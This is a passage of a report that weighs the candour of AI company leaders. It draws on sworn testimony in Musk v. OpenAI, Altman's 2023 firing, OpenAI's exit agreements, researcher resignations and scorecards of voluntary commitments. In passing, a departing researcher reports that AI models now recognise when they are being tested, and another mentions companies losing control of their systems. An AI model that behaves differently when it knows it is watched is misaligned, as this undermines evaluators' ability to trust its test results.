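Digitopoly warns that Mallaby's later chapters fall between history and journalism and will soon go out of date. They did within months, when Hassabis stepped down. Still, biographers have properly studied only Hassabis and Altman. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk came out in 2023, the year Musk founded xAI, so it has little on how he would run the company. Steven Levy's history of Facebook appeared in 2020, well before Zuckerberg began spending heavily on frontier models. The newer works mostly show Musk and Zuckerberg through other people. Mallaby writes that after DeepMind rejected Musk's bid in 2014, Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Musk has always said that he feared Google's control of it, and McCluskey complains that Mallaby barely explains why DeepMind turned him down.

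Amodei has the most to gain from this gap in coverage. Journalists have profiled him, but nobody seems to have published a book about him on the scale of Mallaby's or an investigation like Farrow and Marantz's, in which he appears mainly as a wronged colleague who kept notes. Farrow and Marantz took more than a year to establish that the complaints about Altman reflected a pattern of behaviour and didn't just come from his enemies. Until someone investigates Amodei as thoroughly, the shortage of such allegations against him is weak evidence that he treats people any better.

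## Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Farrow and Marantz left many of their sources unnamed, so readers had to trust the reporters' judgement of them. In April and May 2026, some of the people who had worked most closely with Altman gave sworn testimony about him under their own names at a federal trial in Oakland, California.

Musk filed the case on 5 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He said that he had given $38 million to a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity and that Altman and Brockman had shifted it to making money behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused them of enriching themselves unjustly and of breaching a charitable trust by using his gift for something other than its agreed purpose. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of helping them.

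SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's restructuring, remove both men and take up to $180 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Fortune, the money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to Musk.

### How OpenAI changed its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which cannot have shareholders. By 2017 its founders had concluded that building AGI would take more money than donors were likely to give, so they discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk and the other founders could not agree on who would control it, and he left in 2018.

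In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. It capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion since then and may use OpenAI's technology in its own products, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*.

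In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have owned shares in it but lost control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the conversion that October and abolished the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and owned about 26% of the company at the time of the conversion.

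Because the nonprofit never formally lost control, the dispute depends on what exactly Altman and Brockman promised. They have arguably kept their word if they promised that a nonprofit would stay in charge, but they have broken it if they promised that OpenAI would never become a business that makes its investors rich.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit before a trial. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk by email about their motives, and she found those emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). Law360 puts his donations at over $44 million, though reports of the trial mostly say $38 million. In January 2026 she also refused to decide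 his main claims without a trial, Law360 reported.

Brockman's private journal was among the most awkward exhibits for OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that he didn't want to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because if they adopted a commercial form three months later, "it was a lie". He clearly saw that such a promise could mislead Musk, but he may have been trying to avoid making a false one. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context. Musk was himself negotiating over a for-profit company at the time.

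### The firing and return of Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, who was also its chief scientist; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). They added that this had hindered the board in carrying out its duties, but gave no examples.

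Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had withheld information from the board and lied to it, as reported in Fox Business's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*.

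The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. When she began working to bring Altman back, they replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Bloomberg. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman days before, signed it too. Altman returned five days after the dismissal, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

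At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers pointed to this letter as a sign of the staff's confidence in Altman. It is weak evidence of his honesty. Many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and they stood to lose that money if the company collapsed. Most also had no way of knowing what he had told the board. Toner says that staff thought they were choosing between Altman's return and the destruction of OpenAI. Even someone who distrusted him might readily have chosen his return on those terms.

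The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions but kept the full findings private. The lawyers concluded that the old board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances.

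OpenAI did not disclose in the summary whether Altman had misled the directors, as the old board had alleged. The Decoder reports that Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had neither explained how the firm reached its view nor shared the report inside or outside the company. The directors overseeing the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had a particular reason to publish more than a summary.

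### Murati

The court played Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether by autumn 2023 she had thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always", according to The Straits Times' *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. She said he had undermined her work and set other executives against one another.

Murati's most specific allegation concerned safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release, and she testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had decided one model did not need to go through it. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said "no". Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She then made sure the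 model went through the review.

This is good evidence that Altman gave Murati a false account. It is weaker evidence that he lied, because she was not present when he spoke to the lawyers and he might have misunderstood a vague answer. If he did lie, this is one of the most damaging episodes in the case, because a chief executive who fears his own product should want the review. Murati herself called her criticism "completely management related".

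Musk's side also produced a memo, headed as feedback that only Altman could read, that Murati wrote to him in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. "The constant panic around our projects, people, goals etc generates chaos and churn," she wrote, and she complained that the company tried to do everything and do it fast. She did not yet run Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI company, and there was no lawsuit to influence. The memo confirms that she was unhappy with Altman's leadership long before his firing, but the passages that reporters quoted are about disorder and don't mention dishonesty.

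Murati helped to bring Altman back. She testified that OpenAI had been at catastrophic risk of falling apart, and that after his return he kept telling different people what he thought they wanted to hear. In June 2026 she said at a conference that the company would probably have broken up without her quick action. Toner said in her deposition that Murati had been watching to see how things would turn out, without realising that she was the one deciding it. But Murati's position is coherent, because she could think Altman unreliable and still consider a collapse worse. Some of the people who signed the staff letter may have thought the same.

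### Sutskever, Toner and McCauley

Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings as a leader for more than a year before the vote. He put many of them in a 52-page memo to the other directors, one of the documents that Farrow and Marantz later obtained. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that most of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati, and that he had not checked some of its claims with the people they concerned. Where the memo repeats what Murati told him, it does not independently corroborate her account.

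Sutskever's later behaviour is easier to explain if he was sincere. He had worked with Altman for eight years, and he risked that relationship and a valuable stake in OpenAI by voting to dismiss him. When the company seemed about to collapse, he signed the letter asking for Altman back. He left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, so he was a competitor by the time he testified.

Toner and McCauley testified that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, the Los Angeles Times reports. They saw less of him than Murati did, but they were among the directors he had failed to inform, according to the board's statement. One of the board's worries was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to users in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had approved it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch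 report, describes the release as one of the red flags that led to the firing. That account seems to conflict with WilmerHale's conclusion that product safety concerns did not lead to the firing. They could both be true if the directors were more concerned that Altman had not told them about the release than about the release itself.

Both women lost their seats because of the vote, so they have a reason to remember it as justified. But neither runs a competing company, which was unusual in this trial.

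### Achiam, Taylor and Altman

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had "been honest with me" in all their direct dealings. He may well be right. Nobody claims that Altman deceives everyone, and a man who tells people what they want to hear will have many colleagues who never catch him in a contradiction. Achiam also still worked for Altman when he testified.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its policy. Altman had investments worth billions in companies that did business with OpenAI, and he testified that he generally stayed out of decisions where a conflict might arise. Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return, so his testimony is about how Altman treated a board that knew why the last one had fired him. Almost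 anyone would have been careful in that position, though the firing may also have made Altman more forthright.

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Under cross-examination, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he considered himself an honest person, and he answered, "I believe so." When Molo challenged the hedge, Altman changed his answer to yes. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that he also said repeatedly that he had not seen his former colleagues' testimony about him. Most of their allegations therefore went unanswered.

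### Musk's motives

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and received no shares in return. That is better evidence that he cared about its purpose than a speech would be, though he could easily afford the money. He testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google because its approach to safety worried him. Altman had expressed a similar wish for a counterweight in his "Manhattan Project" email.

Altman said Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports his testimony that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so. But in 2017, seven years before Musk sued, Sutskever and Brockman had already warned him that the control he was asking for could make him a dictator. If Musk was willing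 to run a commercial OpenAI himself, he probably objected less to profit than to other people being in charge. Like many founders, he may have thought humanity would be safer with him in control.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Musk admitted in court that he stopped his quarterly $5 million donations in 2017 and stopped paying OpenAI's office rent in 2020. He sued only in 2024, after launching xAI. He then called OpenAI's restructuring the theft of a charity, but CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped its own status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI refused. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified about the company's safety record, conceded under questioning that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

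Musk's request that the money go to charity is almost no evidence that he was acting selflessly, because a judgment of that size would have crippled xAI's main competitor wherever the money went. A cheated donor and a ruthless competitor would both have asked for such a judgment and wanted Altman removed.

Musk's companies have also brought purely commercial cases against OpenAI. Stempel (2026), in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the court later refused OpenAI $1 million in legal fees because the allegations weren't "objectively specious". According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), a competition case is due for trial in Texas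 on 15 March 2027. X and xAI accuse OpenAI of shutting rival chatbots out of the iPhone, and OpenAI answers that its deal with Apple isn't exclusive.

Musk was also away during closing arguments, although the judge had ordered him to stay available. He was in China with President Trump. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, pointed out the empty seat to the jury.

### What the court decided on 18 May 2026

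After deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, so his claims were late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrongs before 5 August 2021. OpenAI could cite a September 2020 tweet in which Musk called the company "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk still had an arguable case on timing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to rule on the question herself because it depended on disputed facts, according to Schrager in the Daily Journal.

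The jurors first found that the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were out of time. Following the jury form's instructions, they stopped there, as the legal site Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. They never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise, or whether Musk had wronged OpenAI by hiring its staff for a rival. The claim against Microsoft failed automatically because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

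The jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision. She accepted the verdict at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026), and confirmed it in an order two days later. No court has ruled on whether Altman lied, whether he and Brockman betrayed the nonprofit, or whether Musk's gifts legally bound them to anything.

The finding on timing still bears a little on candour. If Musk knew enough to sue by August 2021, OpenAI can't have hidden its commercial turn from him very well before then. According to PBS, Altman's side argued that Musk had known of the plans all along. If he had, it would be harder to believe that they deceived him, but his knowledge would not excuse them if they had accepted money for one purpose and spent it on another.

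Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and vowed to appeal, but he could not do so immediately because other claims in the case were unresolved. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the part he had lost, which would have let him appeal. Mondaq reports that by the autumn she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae reported only that he had said he would appeal. The rest of the case concerns competition law, false advertising and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. In July the judge appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole case.

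### What the oath adds and partisan selection takes away

Lying under oath is a crime, but witnesses run much risk of prosecution only when their statements are fairly precise. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that Altman does not "believe" he is honest, or that Achiam does not "feel" it. Murati took a greater risk when she testified about what Kwon had told her, because Kwon and the company's emails could contradict her. The oath therefore adds more weight to her account of the safety review than to anyone's opinion of Altman's character.

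Cross-examination is most useful for extracting facts that a witness would rather not volunteer, such as the dates when Musk stopped giving money or Campbell's low opinion of xAI, and much less useful for judging a witness's character. Altman came across as meek and Musk as combative, telling Savitt that his questions were "designed to trick me, essentially". Psychologists who pooled hundreds of experiments found that people can tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

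Documents from the time have an advantage over later testimony because their writers didn't yet know what would happen. Brockman wrote his journal before OpenAI had anything valuable enough to sue over, and Murati wrote her memo before ChatGPT made the company famous. But lawyers choose which pages to read out, so the excerpts may not be representative.

Lawyers also decide which witnesses to call. One of the defence lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that the team had been "disciplined on what witnesses we did and did not call", and that when a cross-examination would gain them nothing they "left well enough alone". Molo put to Altman comments from eight people, Musk among them, that Altman had misled or lied to others. Eight would be a large share of the dozen people who worked most closely with Altman, but a tiny share of the hundreds he has dealt with. Musk's lawyers had strong reason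 to look for people with complaints, and OpenAI's lawyers for people without them. Questioning everyone who has reported directly to Altman would be a fairer test, but neither side had any interest in doing that.

The trial was also a poor test of whether Altman means what he says about AI's dangers. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI risk, so the lawyers asked at length about Altman's honesty with colleagues and much less about what he fears.

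### Toner's case against relying on one person

Toner, who now directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, returned to the subject in November 2026 on The Verge's podcast Decoder. Asked whether she would fire Altman again, she said "of course". On whether he can be trusted, she argued that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures, and more people with more perspectives involved, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

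She had already extended the point beyond OpenAI in a September radio interview, reproduced in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She said the leading companies all say they want to build AI the right way, but questioned whether the public can trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck". Aronoff (2026) makes a harsher version of the argument in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*. She thinks it suits technology executives if the public discusses their moral character, because the public then isn't discussing how to regulate their companies.

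Toner's own experience is the best objection to her argument. In 2023 OpenAI had a structure that was supposed to work whoever ran the company. A nonprofit board with no duty to investors could dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman. He was reinstated within five days because the staff and Microsoft could take most of what made OpenAI valuable elsewhere. The board also depended on Altman for much of its information, so the lack of candour it accused him of made the accusation harder to prove. A better structure would need sources of information that the chief executive does not control and enough outside support to survive a threatened walkout. A law could provide both, and the outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit could provide them in part.

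Altman does not seem to have answered Toner directly. Later that month, an interviewer asked him whether Anthropic's approach to AI was safe. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes his reply: "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He called for shared safety standards and more openness between companies. He was accepting half of Toner's argument, that nobody should have to take a rival's word for its safety.

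The nonprofit's board is still the body inside OpenAI that could overrule Altman. Its agreement with California's attorney general required it to add, within a year, one director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment brought the number of such directors to two out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. The other nine sit on both boards, although the nonprofit's board is supposed to restrain the company.

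## Resignations, open letters and exit agreements

Unlike the witnesses in Musk's case, most people who leave an AI company are never required to testify, so the public hears from them only if they choose to speak and haven't signed a promise to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such a promise and threatened to take their shares if they refused.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

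OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Equity "vests", or becomes the employee's own, after a set time in the job. Technology workers often accept a lower salary in return for equity, and they normally keep what has vested when they leave.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the exit terms that OpenAI gave departing employees. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her reporting that a non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars, according to a passage that the blogger Willison quotes. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports.

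In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most departing employees gave in and signed, but one man declined and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and he was embarrassed. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. But the threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out, so it may have done harm even though nobody lost equity.

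Days later Piper published documents that made Altman's denial harder to believe. He had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Another executive, Jason Kwon, had contradicted Altman's account of a safety review, according to Murati's testimony. Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet he had signed a separation letter, quoted by the blogger Hasnain, that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

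Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* interpreted the documents as suggesting that Altman knew. They show at least that he had the chance to know. Chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read the clause. Or he may have known about the power without knowing that his staff used it as a threat. The separation letter is more awkward for Kwon, because it states the condition in one plain sentence.

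Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about what he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov made the statement in a declaration filed in Musk's case alongside a brief by 12 former employees. His opinion of Altman's integrity can't establish whether Altman had read the clause.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, or enforce the non-disparagement clause. It dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it unless it was mutual. Kwon's team may have noticed the problem before Piper exposed it, as he says, but OpenAI announced these changes only afterwards. A leader who fears AI has a strong reason to let safety researchers warn the public after they leave. OpenAI kept the clause for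 about five years, which is evidence either that its leaders did not think hard about this or that they cared more about avoiding criticism.

### Terms at other companies

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though it says it never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 one of its founders wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and some foreign employment contracts. He said that this conflicted with the company's mission, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. That October Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

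In March 2025 Meta enforced such a clause by persuading an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company. The book was not mainly about AI, but the case might well make researchers leaving Meta's AI laboratory more cautious about what they say. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some British staff not to join a competitor for up to a year, which restricts where they work more than what they say.

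### Why silence is weak evidence

An invented example shows how much these agreements can distort the record. Of 100 people who leave a company, 40 have serious worries about its conduct. If they are free to talk and half of the worried ones do, 80 people stay silent, of whom 20 (25%) are worried. If the company threatens their equity and only two of the 40 speak, 98 people stay silent, of whom 38 (39%) are worried. Silence then offers almost no reassurance, because the share of worried people among the silent is close to the 40% among everyone who left.

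Outsiders couldn't make this correction for OpenAI before May 2024, because the agreement was secret. The agreement, which restricted criticism but not praise, also affected which critics outsiders heard. A mildly worried employee had little reason to risk millions of dollars by speaking, but a terrified one might have, so the few who spoke were probably more alarmed than the typical departing employee.

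### Kokotajlo and Leike

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign. Alexander puts the equity he risked at $2 million and says that Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. In June 2024 Kokotajlo said of his former colleagues that "they are recklessly racing" to be first to AGI, a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

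He kept the equity because OpenAI withdrew the threat, but he expected to lose it when he refused. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he believed OpenAI was reckless. It is much weaker evidence about Altman, who could sincerely believe that OpenAI was being careful.

Jan Leike led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, which OpenAI had publicly promised it. His account is better evidence about the company's priorities than a general warning, because he had asked for the resources himself. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

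Leike joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work. He therefore had less to lose by criticising OpenAI than someone leaving the industry would have, and his new employer stood to gain from the criticism. The move also suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was building frontier AI rather than to building it at all.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

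He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he had seen first-hand how quickly the models were improving. He told NPR that nobody yet knows how to control them safely or whether anyone will find out in time (WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). He also said that models now recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

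But Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of specific misconduct. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought people there were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon no longer found this argument for racing good enough.

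He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in public "to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately", as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). If he is right, they understate the danger in public, contrary to the accusation that AI companies exaggerate it to sell their products. He didn't name the executives, so outsiders can't tell whether they include Amodei or Altman.

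Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Alexander guesses that Coxon gave up millions of dollars, but Coxon has not published a figure. He still owns OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor asked him in November why he had not given them up, he answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." The shares damage his moral standing more than the credibility of his testimony. They give him a reason to attack Anthropic and spare OpenAI, but he was harsher about OpenAI, saying that many people there had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

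Coxon's critics see a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies. He says he decided alone, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that they quickly spread his posts, and that some of their organisations' funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Their help partly explains why his warning spread so widely, but it doesn't show that anyone told him to resign. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

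Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, and neither company answered NPR. Amodei replied on CNN a few days later. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but criticising how fast the whole industry was moving, as quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* Amodei was partly right. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon considers Anthropic's efforts genuine and thinks no company can do this responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. But Coxon had also written that neither company was acting responsibly, which Amodei left out.

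By November Coxon was less sure about leaving. He said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. He was also more cynical about his old employers, accusing them of "lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees". That is his inference about their motives, and the reports of the event contain no evidence for it. It is plausible, though, because researchers who can easily find other jobs have some power over a chief executive who needs them.

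### Joe Benton

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. He had managed work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

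Unlike Coxon, Benton had worked directly on safety, which makes that judgement more informative. He did not say what equity, if any, he gave up. He and Coxon were once on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they may have influenced each other and are not fully independent witnesses.

Benton was joining the evaluation group METR. He wants companies to report more incidents and near misses, and to submit to independent checks. METR would benefit from independent checks, but Benton had worked in a place where, he says, a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He also said companies that agreed to slow down together would risk prosecution or lawsuits under competition law. A leader who sincerely wanted such an agreement would therefore have reason to ask for the law to be changed first.

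### Those who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), had been Benton's manager. He replied to Coxon's posts, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve it. But he also said that he believed the company was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low.

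His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees are generally more worried. That matches Coxon's claim about private fear, though Marks was not describing particular leaders. He thinks developers carry on because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible ones. He stays because he hopes his safety research will make a catastrophe less likely.

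Hubinger and Marks probably know more about Anthropic's safety work than Coxon did after four months in pretraining. But their equity and careers also give them reasons to stay, so their staying is weak evidence that the company is responsible. Their public statements are better evidence, because an employee who wanted only to protect his shares would be unlikely to announce, weeks before a stock market listing, that his employer had no plan for its central safety problem. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy. Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether someone worried about it should help build the technology.

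Both men posted under their own names, which some OpenAI employees had been afraid to do in 2024. This also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour on candour.

### The collective letters

In June 2024, months after OpenAI's staff signed the letter for Altman's return, 13 people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

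The thirteen signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The signatories were a tiny share of the people who had worked at the two companies, but given the exit agreements, we cannot assume the rest were satisfied.

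"Pacing the Frontier", published at the end of July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Amodei, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By September, more than 1,300 AI company staff had signed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

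Many people signed, but each signature is weaker evidence of conviction than one on the 2024 letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with his own chief executive, and nobody who signed had to slow down before governments acted. The date is more informative than the number of signatures, because some critics found it suspicious that Amodei called for a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation. He had signed much the same request six weeks earlier, when few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

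## Scorecards that grade companies against their promises

People who leave AI companies choose what to talk about, and most of them know only one or two companies well. Researchers who compile scorecards avoid both problems by asking the same questions about every company. But they get many of their answers from what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

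In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not among the 16. The commitments cover generative models more powerful than those available at the time. The companies said they would keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues.

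*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One commitment, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score.

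Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four settled the rest by discussion. Companies earned about half the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect, and they blame much of the difficulty on the vague wording of the commitments.

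The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only months earlier, came last with 13.3%. The table shows the points earned by the four signatories whose leaders matter most to this report.

| Commitment (points available) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking their own models to find flaws (3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 35% |
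| Sharing information on risks (4) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 53% |
| Securing model weights (3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made images and audio (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting (7) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society (4) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 35% |
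| **Total (30)** | **25** | **24** | **23** | **20** | **53%** |

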